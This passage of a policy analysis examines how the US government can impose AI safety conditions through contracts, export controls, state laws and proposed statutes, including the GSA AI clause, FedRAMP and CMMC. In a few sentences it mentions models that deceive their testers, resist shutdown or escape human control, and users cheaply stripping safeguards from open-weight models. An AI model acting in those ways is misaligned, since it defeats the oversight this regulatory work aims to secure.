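Federally supplied electricity gives the government narrower leverage. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had to approve a large electricity supply for xAI's data centre in Memphis. It could slow such a project by refusing, but it has no general authority over AI safety. xAI also installed its own gas turbines, so the utility's control of the grid connection was not decisive.

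Federally provided computing matters mostly to universities. The National Science Foundation runs a pilot programme that gives researchers access to supercomputers and commercial AI tools. Safety terms on that access could influence academic laboratories, which often cannot pay for similar equipment. Developers that spend billions of dollars on their own computing do not need the programme.

### Developers outside the reach of purchasing

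Some developers, such as the start-up Safe Superintelligence, have no federal sales. Both *F* and *R* in the compliance rule are zero for them, so any condition with a cost gives them a reason to refuse. The government could reach them only through their suppliers or investors, or by direct regulation.

Open-weight models are even harder to reach. The developer publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The user may never sign a contract with the developer or pay it anything.

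The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models of this kind, including by requesting documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In their joint report of 20 November, the committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems. They concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete on both price and performance.

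Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen models shows how little a purchasing rule could affect a model's original developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American infrastructure, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba would lose no direct payment if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

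The committees therefore propose pressuring the users. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The proposal goes further than the No Adversarial AI Act, an earlier bipartisan bill that would stop agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries unless they got special approval, according to MeriTalk.

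A ban limited to federal contract work would be close to a product condition. A defence contractor could not use Qwen to write software for the Pentagon but could keep using it for other customers. Companies such as Airbnb, which sell mainly to the public, would have little reason to stop using it. Congress went further in Section 889 of the 2018 defence authorisation act, which bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE, even for work unrelated to their federal contracts. A similar law for AI models would cover much more of each contractor's business, and its legal authority would be clear.

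Enforcement would be harder than it was for telecommunications equipment. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a mobile phone mast, but the House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A contractor might therefore break the rule without knowing it. Replacing a model can take months, but a contractor that discovered the problem early would pay much less than the cost of the $5 billion programme Congress funded to remove Chinese network equipment.

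The proposal would do even less about deliberate misuse. The committees report that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Users can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A criminal who does this has no federal contract to lose, and Zhipu cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

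The committees' plan for an American open-weight initiative may be a better use of federal money. If the government helped pay for an open-weight model, it could require safety tests before the developer published the weights, while the developer still controlled every copy. Companies that choose Chinese models mainly for their price would then have a tested alternative, though the Chinese models would remain on the market.

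## What AI contract clauses require and how compliance is checked

Even with clear legal authority and enough leverage, the government has to write a safety duty into a contract and check whether the supplier has met it. The GSA AI clause is the broadest attempt so far to set contract terms for AI across civilian agencies. It has detailed rules on government data, but no version of it has required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Two older cybersecurity schemes give some idea of what checking such a duty would involve.

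### What the White House told agencies to demand

The clause grew out of three OMB memos. M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or medical care, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. M-25-22, issued the same day, covers how agencies buy AI and directs them to protect their data, avoid depending on one supplier and favour American AI. *AI for Government* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, links GSA's ban on training models with government data to this memo.

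The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's order on "woke AI". It requires agencies to obtain documents from sellers of large language models and to include the order's principles of truthfulness and neutrality in their purchasing requirements.

None of the memos requires a developer to show that its model cannot help someone build a biological weapon or that the model stays under human control. M-25-21 comes closest, but it imposes duties on the agency, and these concern the agency's own use of the system.

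### How GSA rewrote the clause

GSA released its first draft on 6 March 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*), a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the phrase "any lawful use". The draft contained similar wording. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) required the supplier to give the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

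The draft's ban would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is running, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). These filters often stop users who have found a way around the model's training. The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, so a model could have kept the refusals it learned in training.

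GSA's second draft, published on 17 June, replaced the "any lawful" licence with one covering only the purposes of the particular contract and the features the supplier sells commercially, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The draft also dropped the ban on refusals, according to law firm Wiley's briefing *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA released the final version at the end of September and made it mandatory from 19 October. Neither Wiley nor the trade press has reported that the "any lawful" licence returned in that version.

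| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including document tools, but not a supplier's internal tools |
| Other companies affected | The main contractor answers for any company whose AI it uses | Flow-down to four types of company, such as developers and integrators | Flow-down to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data |
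| Notice within 72 hours | Security incidents | Security incidents, and any known breach of the clause | Material breaches of the clause |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must "maximize" use of models under US control | Suppliers need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow a list of principles | The model "must" be truthful and neutral | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
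| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system | No cap | A cap that each contracting officer fills in | At most 25% of the affected order |

In all three versions, the clause takes precedence over a developer's own terms of service if the two conflict. In the March version, this would have overridden a usage policy that prohibited, for example, mass surveillance. Without the broad licence and the ban on refusals, a usage policy probably no longer conflicts with the clause, so the developer's limits would normally apply unless the agency negotiated their removal.

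### What suppliers objected to

#### Responsibility for someone else's model

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many from companies that sell AI products built on models they did not train. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such companies cannot guarantee a model's neutrality, stop the developer's staff from reading content, or find out how the model works inside.

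The June draft let the main contractor show that it had been careful either by passing the terms down to the developer or by getting a signed statement from the developer that it had met them. The Coalition replied that the big developers sell on standard terms they do not negotiate, and do not sign statements for individual customers. Its members have an obvious interest in less liability, but the problem is real. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities would be useless if it fell on an integrator that could not run the test.

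The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the leading developers and publish a list of models that contractors may use. This would suit a safety test better than a flow-down would, because one test could cover a model that hundreds of contractors use. GSA did not adopt the suggestion and instead softened the main contractor's duty to vet its subcontractors. The contractor must now use "best efforts" and can rely on flow-downs, signed statements and records of its own checks, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

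GSA limited the 72-hour notice requirement to material violations for a similar reason. The Coalition had pointed out that the original wording, "any known non-adherence," would include trivial paperwork errors.

#### Open models

The chipmaker Nvidia objected that a flow-down could bind the publisher of an open model, who may have no dealings with the government and never receive its data. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected that it would be responsible for models it does not control. The company asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency has no independent authority to make a governmentwide one (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). That argument seems weaker than Palantir suggests, since GSA is setting terms for contracts under its own acquisition regulation, even though other agencies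 order from those contracts.

GSA largely accepted Nvidia's principle that obligations should "follow the data". The October clause defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something for the contract and handles government data. A developer that only posts its model weights online probably falls outside that definition.

Under the clause, contractors are exempt from passing down the foreign-control terms only for fully open models and open-source components, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A fully open model has public code, weights and training data. An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, comes without its training code and data. The distinction makes sense for security, because outsiders can examine a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering.

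Tying duties to data works well for privacy but badly for safety, because the developer decides what a model can do even if the developer never sees an agency's files. If a contractor runs the model on its own servers, the October flow-down might not apply to the developer.

#### Neutrality

The March draft required AI to be a nonpartisan tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". In June, GSA deleted the example but kept the rest, and replaced the duty to make an effort with an absolute duty. The Coalition objected that every language model makes factual errors and that nobody can test consistently for "neutral, nonpartisan". A supplier could configure a product correctly and still be liable for the underlying model's behaviour.

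GSA then removed most of this language, and Jessica Tillipman's response was "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). A supplier must still disclose, on request, how it tests for the "unbiased AI principles", and the government may still check a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to pressure a supplier, but with much less scope than before.

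### Which duties concern safety

Most of the clause is about data. The government owns what it submits to a model and, with some exceptions for the supplier's own material, what the model produces. The supplier may not train models on that data for other customers. The drafts also required the supplier to limit which staff could see the data and to delete it when the contract ended. Fewer terms concern accuracy and neutrality.

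No term requires anyone to measure whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, resist being shut down or deceive the people overseeing it. Three terms come near the subject:

- The supplier must tell the government within seven days if it identifies a material change that materially weakens a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints".
- The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses.
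- The government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed this only until the supplier fixed the problem.

The power to test is the most useful of these because an agency could add a test for dangerous capabilities without amending the clause, but agencies don't have to use it. The March draft described the tests as tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Such tests can show how well the safeguards work in that setting, but not what the model could do without them.

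The first two drafts had a similar gap in incident reporting. They used the definition in a 2014 information security law, under which an incident is broadly something that endangers data or computer systems. A supplier would have to report that an AI agent had deleted an agency's records, but a developer probably would not have to report finding in its own laboratory that the same model was misleading its testers. The Coalition asked GSA to define AI incidents separately to avoid duplicate reports. A separate definition could also have covered signs that a model was escaping human control.

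### In force before the formal rule

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from the standard purchasing rules for a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers could use it as soon as GSA released it, three weeks before it became mandatory. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had asked for the duties to be phased in. The clause will stay in place until GSA withdraws it or, after another comment period, replaces it with a formal rule.

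Agencies now normally issue class deviations first and propose formal rules later. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes how the FAR Council also did this in an overhaul of federal purchasing that began in 2025. An earlier version of GSA's memo on its deviations allowed the deviations to add new language if an executive order or OMB memo required it.

The legal risk comes from 41 U.S.C. 1707, which requires 60 days' notice of purchasing policies that are costly or have a significant effect outside the agency. This statute is suppliers' main protection because ordinary rulemaking law exempts government contracts from its comment requirement. The agency must also accept comments for at least 30 days. If it waives these steps because of urgency, the policy is only temporary, and the agency must take comments afterwards.

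GSA has a good defence. It published the June draft in a Federal Register notice (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026), allowed 47 days for comments and warned that a deviation might follow. The clause became mandatory 124 days after publication.

A challenger would do better to argue that GSA adopted a clause it had never published for comment. Courts generally let an agency change a proposal in response to comments if the people affected could have anticipated the change. The June draft exempted language models inside common products such as word processors, but the October clause expressly covers document and productivity tools. A software company that relied on the exemption could say it had no reason to comment. GSA would answer that it had specifically asked the public about the clause's scope. The outcome is uncertain,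 and a court that agreed with the company might suspend the clause only for that company.

An agency would be in a much weaker position if it added dangerous-capability tests to the final text without first proposing them. It could avoid this by publishing the proposed tests and waiting 60 days, which is short compared with the time needed to set up a testing scheme.

### FedRAMP: approving a product once for many agencies

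FedRAMP, the approval programme for cloud services, has more experience with outside testing than any federal AI scheme. OMB created it in December 2011 and gave agencies until June 2014 to bring the cloud services they already used into line, so the requirement became binding after two and a half years. Congress did not write the programme into law until December 2022. The traditional process has five steps:

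1. The provider and an agency decide how much harm a breach would cause, and rate the service low, moderate or high.
2. The provider puts in place the security controls for that level, which come from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The moderate level has more than 300.
3. An accredited outside assessor, whom the provider usually pays, tests the controls.
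4. The agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can then reuse the work.
5. The provider scans for weaknesses every month, and an assessor tests a selection of the controls again each year.

The agencies were the weak point. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 24 of them for a report in December 2019. Their authorisations through FedRAMP had risen from 390 to 926 in two years, but 15 of the 24 said they did not always use the programme, more than five years after the deadline. One was using 90 cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and the other 14 were using 157 between them. An agency that wants a product has little reason to enforce a rule against its supplier, and OMB was not monitoring whether agencies complied.

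Cost was another problem. In a second report in January 2024, GAO found that providers' estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from about $300,000 to $3.7 million. A leading AI developer could easily afford this, but a small one might decide not to sell to the government. In 2025 GSA began a faster version of the process, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on long documents.

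### CMMC: from self-reporting to certification

The Pentagon took much longer to require outside checks on its suppliers. In November 2013 it began requiring contractors to protect sensitive technical information on their own networks. It later gave them until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, but it mostly relied on their own statements that they had done so.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks to those requirements. The Pentagon issued a first version in 2020, simplified it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025. A contractor determines which level its information requires, assesses its systems and enters the result in a government database. A senior official confirms every year that the contractor still complies. At Level 1, for the least sensitive information, the contractor assesses itself against 15 requirements.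 At Level 2 it must meet all 110, and an accredited outside firm checks compliance every three years for most contracts. Government assessors check compliance at Level 3.

Under the 2025 rule, outside certification would become a general condition of Level 2 contracts on 10 November 2026, 13 years after the first rule and nearly nine years after the deadline for meeting the 110 requirements.

Few companies were ready when CMMC entered contracts in 2025. The Pentagon had estimated a year earlier that about 76,600 would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment, but assessors had certified well under 1,000, and fewer than 100 firms were authorised to carry out the assessments. In a 2025 survey for CyberSheath, only 1% of defence contractors felt fully prepared. CyberSheath sells compliance services and benefits from alarming results, but the small number of certificates is consistent with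 the survey.

CMMC also shows that a contract term may achieve little without inspection. Contractors had promised for years to meet the requirements, but many had not. An AI clause that relied on developers' own statements about safety could easily have the same result.

### Penalties for false statements

The False Claims Act, which also backs the diversity certification, is the government's main tool against contractors that lie about compliance. A company is liable only if it makes the false claim or statement knowingly, which includes reckless disregard for the truth. It owes triple the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, which in 2025 was between $14,308 and $28,619. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

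The Justice Department has used the Act to enforce cybersecurity promises since it began an initiative in October 2021. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a former employee's case, and Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024.

The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, is the most instructive for AI. In January 2021 the company reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it the true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It had also used an outside email provider without making sure the provider met a standard equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

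Prosecutors could build that case because the company had reported a number and an expert had calculated a different one from the same 110 requirements. A similar case would be hard to build under the GSA AI clause, because prosecutors would have to prove that a supplier's claim to have used "reasonable efforts" towards objectivity was false. A statement that a named model had passed a named test on a certain date would be much easier to check.

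The Act has other limits. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knows about a breach and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material. An agency could therefore weaken a later case if it keeps paying for a model it depends on after learning that the model failed a safety test. Damages are also limited to three times the government's loss, which would be three dollars if the government lost the full price of a one-dollar ChatGPT deal. The fixed penalty for each claim would add more, but the total would still be trivial for a large developer.

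Whistleblowers may matter more than the size of the payment, because most evidence about a model's dangerous behaviour is inside the company that built it. The Act gives employees a financial reason to come forward, but only if the company has made a specific promise to the government and broken it.

### What an AI safety clause would need

The sample product condition discussed earlier depends on whether a model gives "substantial help" with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and two competent testers could disagree about that. FedRAMP and CMMC avoid much of this disagreement by dividing "secure" into hundreds of specific controls. A biological test would need similar detail, such as a fixed set of tasks, the time and tools each tester gets, and how much improvement over an internet search counts as a failure. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA for a risk-based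 standard modelled on NIST's work. But NIST's AI guidance mostly describes how to manage risk and does not set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities.

The test would also have to change as models improve. An agency could name a version of the test in each contract and adopt a newer version at renewal, to avoid the open-ended wording of the contractor mandate.

The government would then need qualified testers. CMMC ran short of security assessors even though they had decades of NIST standards to learn from. There are far fewer AI developers to examine than Pentagon suppliers, so the number of testers is less of a problem than their expertise. A biological test requires people who understand both the science and how to get around a model's safeguards, and some of the test questions may be too dangerous to publish. Government scientists could run the most sensitive tests and leave the rest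 to accredited firms.

Testers' access to the model may be the hardest term to negotiate. The June draft of the GSA AI clause protected suppliers from having to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets. Testers often need to work with a version of the model that has its filters switched off, because users may find ways around the filters, but they don't need to take the weights away. The clause could let them do this work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. It would also have to specify which updates require a new test, since developers change their models far more often than most suppliers rebuild their networks.

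Finally, an agency needs penalties it would be willing to use, and suspension is too harsh for a late report. Under CMMC, a company that meets at least 80% of the Level 2 requirements can get a conditional certificate and 180 days to meet the rest, although it may not postpone some of the most important ones. An AI clause could likewise give a supplier a month to correct its paperwork, withhold part of the payment if it missed the deadline, and suspend the model at once if the model failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons. The agency would need a second approved model available before it signed the contract. Otherwise, the supplier could reasonably expect the agency never to suspend the first one.

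## How conditions compare with direct regulation of AI

Whether funding conditions hold up better than direct regulation depends on which regulation they are compared with. In 2021 the direct regulation was the OSHA rule, but AI has no federal equivalent. As of December 2026, developers face a voluntary federal testing scheme, export controls that officials have used to take models off the market, and state laws in California and New York. Congress has many proposals for a federal statute but has not passed one.

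### Federal control without a new statute

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It cites the President's general authority but no particular statute, which is enough for a voluntary scheme.

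On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available model. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, probably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. Both models became available again on 1 July.

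On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it first gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted the partners. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Only a select group of companies would see the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing to obtain the document (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

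Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. He made the case in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in Lawfare in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The government sets the standard, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model. OpenAI agreed to the limited release, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that Congress never explicitly authorised such a system and that a President could secretly use it to favour one company or political party.

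Conner is right about how the pressure works, although two episodes in a month are limited evidence of a permanent system. A licensing statute would usually give an applicant published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and the lack of these makes the pressure worse for developers. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, similarly argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

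Export controls also give the government far more leverage than purchasing does. The Pentagon could threaten about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue by ending its contract, whereas the Commerce Department could interrupt sales of the company's best models to every customer.

They are also harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the department's work under it from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. A developer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. After the tariff ruling, it might argue that a law about exports does not clearly let officials decide what Americans may use. However, the June restrictions lasted only 19 days. A court can issue an emergency order in that time, but a final judgment would almost certainly have come too late.

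### State laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report on those assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

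New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Neither law sets a test that a model must pass before release, but SB 53 already requires more on catastrophic risk than the GSA AI clause does, and it applies whether or not the developer sells to the government. Its coverage still has gaps. A company with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence, would probably fall below the revenue threshold. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds based on a model's training can also go out of date quickly. Many earlier thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training late in development.

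A President cannot repeal a state law. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). The order also threatened some states' broadband money and asked White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster 2025). Without such a law, the administration has to persuade a court that a state has, for example, restricted speech or burdened interstate commerce. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it should be easier to defend than a ban on releasing models, although companies can also challenge compulsory disclosure on free speech grounds.

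### Proposals for a federal statute

The most detailed recent proposal from a developer is Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains its five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally.
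- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
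- An agency would stop models that reached set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh thinks the power to block training comes close to a "license to train". That power would cover the internal models that a product condition leaves out. A company-wide condition could also cover them, but only at companies that chose to keep their federal contracts.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. He argues that the costs are fixed and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A revenue threshold like California's would answer much of this objection. His point about fixed costs also applies to purchasing conditions, since a small supplier may be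 unable to afford a test that a large one can easily afford.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules the 14-day waiting period Anthropic has adopted for itself. That criticism is fair for the company's own experiment but less so for the proposed law, where the wait would be at least four times as long. If Lifland is right, however, neither a domestic statute nor a contract clause would be enough.

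A statute can also look stricter than it is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The testing would therefore have little effect if CAISI were understaffed. A similar shortage of assessors delayed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certificates.

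Open-weight models are also hard to regulate directly. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulate them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A federal licence would therefore have to apply before publication, when the free speech objection is strongest.

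### The routes side by side

The last row of the table is a hybrid, in which Congress itself writes a safety condition into a purchasing or funding law.

| Route | Legal basis | Developers covered | Time to take effect | Exposure to injunction | Ease of reversal | Public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause from the executive branch | Existing purchasing law | Federal suppliers | 227 days for the GSA AI clause, from first draft | Low to moderate for a product condition, high for a company-wide one | Easy | Good if the agency publishes drafts |
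| June 2026 order | President's general authority | Volunteers with models above a classified threshold | 60 days to design | Low while truly voluntary | Easy | Very poor |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act | Those whose models officials choose to control | Almost immediate | Low | Easy; lifted after 19 days in June | Poor |
| State laws | State legislation | Large developers active in the state | 94 days after signature for SB 53, about a year for RAISE | Moderate | Hard, unless Congress overrides them | Good |
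| Amodei's proposed statute | Congress's power over interstate commerce | Frontier developers, whoever their customers are | Unknown; Congress would have to pass it first | Moderate, mainly over limits on release | Hard | Good, if the regulator publishes its decisions |
| Condition written into a federal statute | Congress's powers over spending and commerce | Suppliers or recipients | Months or years, including time to write rules | Low for testing | Hard | Good |

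GSA took more than seven months to go from its first draft to a mandatory clause, although contract clauses are often described as the quick option. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, but the legislature had spent most of the year on the bill.

The vaccine measures show how quickly a challenger can stop a new requirement. Times in the table are counted from 9 September 2021, when President Biden announced all three measures.

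| Measure | First court order against it | Supreme Court ruling | End of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA rule | 58 days | 126 days | 139 days |
| CMS rule | 81 days | 126 days | 694 days |
| Contractor mandate | 82 days | None | 607 days |

Courts blocked all three vaccine mandates within 12 weeks of the announcement, at least in some states. The Fifth Circuit blocked the OSHA rule the day after its publication. The two funding conditions, the contractor mandate and the CMS rule, lasted only about three weeks longer. The contractor mandate was formally in place for 607 days, but the government never enforced its vaccination deadline. The CMS rule was in force for about 19 months after the Supreme Court's decision.

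A delay of several months could matter more for AI than it did for vaccination. If litigation holds up a safety clause for a year, developers might release an entire generation of models before it takes effect.

### Surviving a lawsuit and surviving an election

People who call a condition "sturdy" may mean that courts will uphold it or that the next President will keep it. A measure can have one of these qualities without the other.

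The contractor minimum wage is the clearest example. President Biden's order survived in the Tenth Circuit, but President Trump still cancelled the increase. President Trump also revoked President Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, although no court had struck it down. That order, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results.

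Measures that Congress has enacted last longer. Section 889, the company-wide condition on Huawei and ZTE equipment, has outlasted two changes of President, and a federal judge in Texas rejected Huawei's constitutional challenge to it in February 2020. The first Trump administration asked for more time to apply it, and the Biden administration could not have repealed it, since only Congress can do that.

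A measure's survival therefore depends less on its form than on who enacted it. A funding condition that rests on an executive order is about as fragile as a regulation that rests on one. Agency rules that went through public comment are somewhat harder to undo, because the agency normally has to repeat that process to repeal them. The GSA AI clause has less protection because GSA can withdraw a class deviation at any time.

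A clause in a signed contract still binds the supplier after an election. But the government would have to enforce a safety clause, and a new administration that disliked it could waive it or ignore breaches. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that only legislation can survive a change of supplier or President. Section 889 and the fate of the executive orders support his argument, though even a statute needs officials willing to enforce it.

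### A weak measure now or a strong one later

Supporters of contract conditions can argue that Congress may take years to act, while an agency can require some testing now. The strength of this argument depends partly on how long Congress would take. A rough way to compare contract conditions with legislation is to multiply, for each, the chance that it takes effect, the protection it gives each month, and the number of months it is in force.

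Suppose a contract clause has an 80% chance of surviving in court, takes effect in 8 months and gives one unit of protection a month. A federal statute would give four units a month, but has only a 30% chance of passing and would take effect in 24 months. These numbers are invented for illustration. After three years:

- Clause: 0.8 × 1 × 28 months = 22.4
- Statute: 0.3 × 4 × 12 months = 14.4

The clause's total stays above the statute's for 56 months. But if a new President cancels the clause in January 2029, about 25 months from now, its total stops at 13.6 and the statute's passes it after about 35 months. In either case, the clause is the better choice for someone who expects the greatest danger within two years, while someone who worries about the 2030s should put more effort into the statute.

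The government can adopt both a weak measure and a strong one, but the weak one could make the strong one less likely by giving the impression that somebody has dealt with the problem. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' findings, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text states that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time", which gives Congress a reason to wait. But Amodei, who signed the accord, was asking for a much stronger law two months later.

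A weak measure can also help prepare for a stronger one. Amodei treats SB 53 as a base for stricter rules, and external audits under the accord would give a future regulator some experience to draw on.

The more serious danger is a measure that is quick but legally doubtful. The contractor mandate did little to raise vaccination before courts stopped it, and it left a Fifth Circuit precedent that would make an ambitious AI clause harder to defend. An agency that wants to act early should therefore begin with a product condition it can clearly justify.

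### Writing the condition into a statute

Congress could combine the two approaches by putting the condition into a purchasing or funding law. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and what those systems must include or leave out. Such a law would settle most of the doubts about legal authority.

Congress has already used contract conditions for AI in a narrow way. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Pentagon to develop requirements for securing the AI it acquires against threats such as theft and tampering, and to add them to its contracting rules. Congress could extend the same approach to tests for dangerous capabilities.

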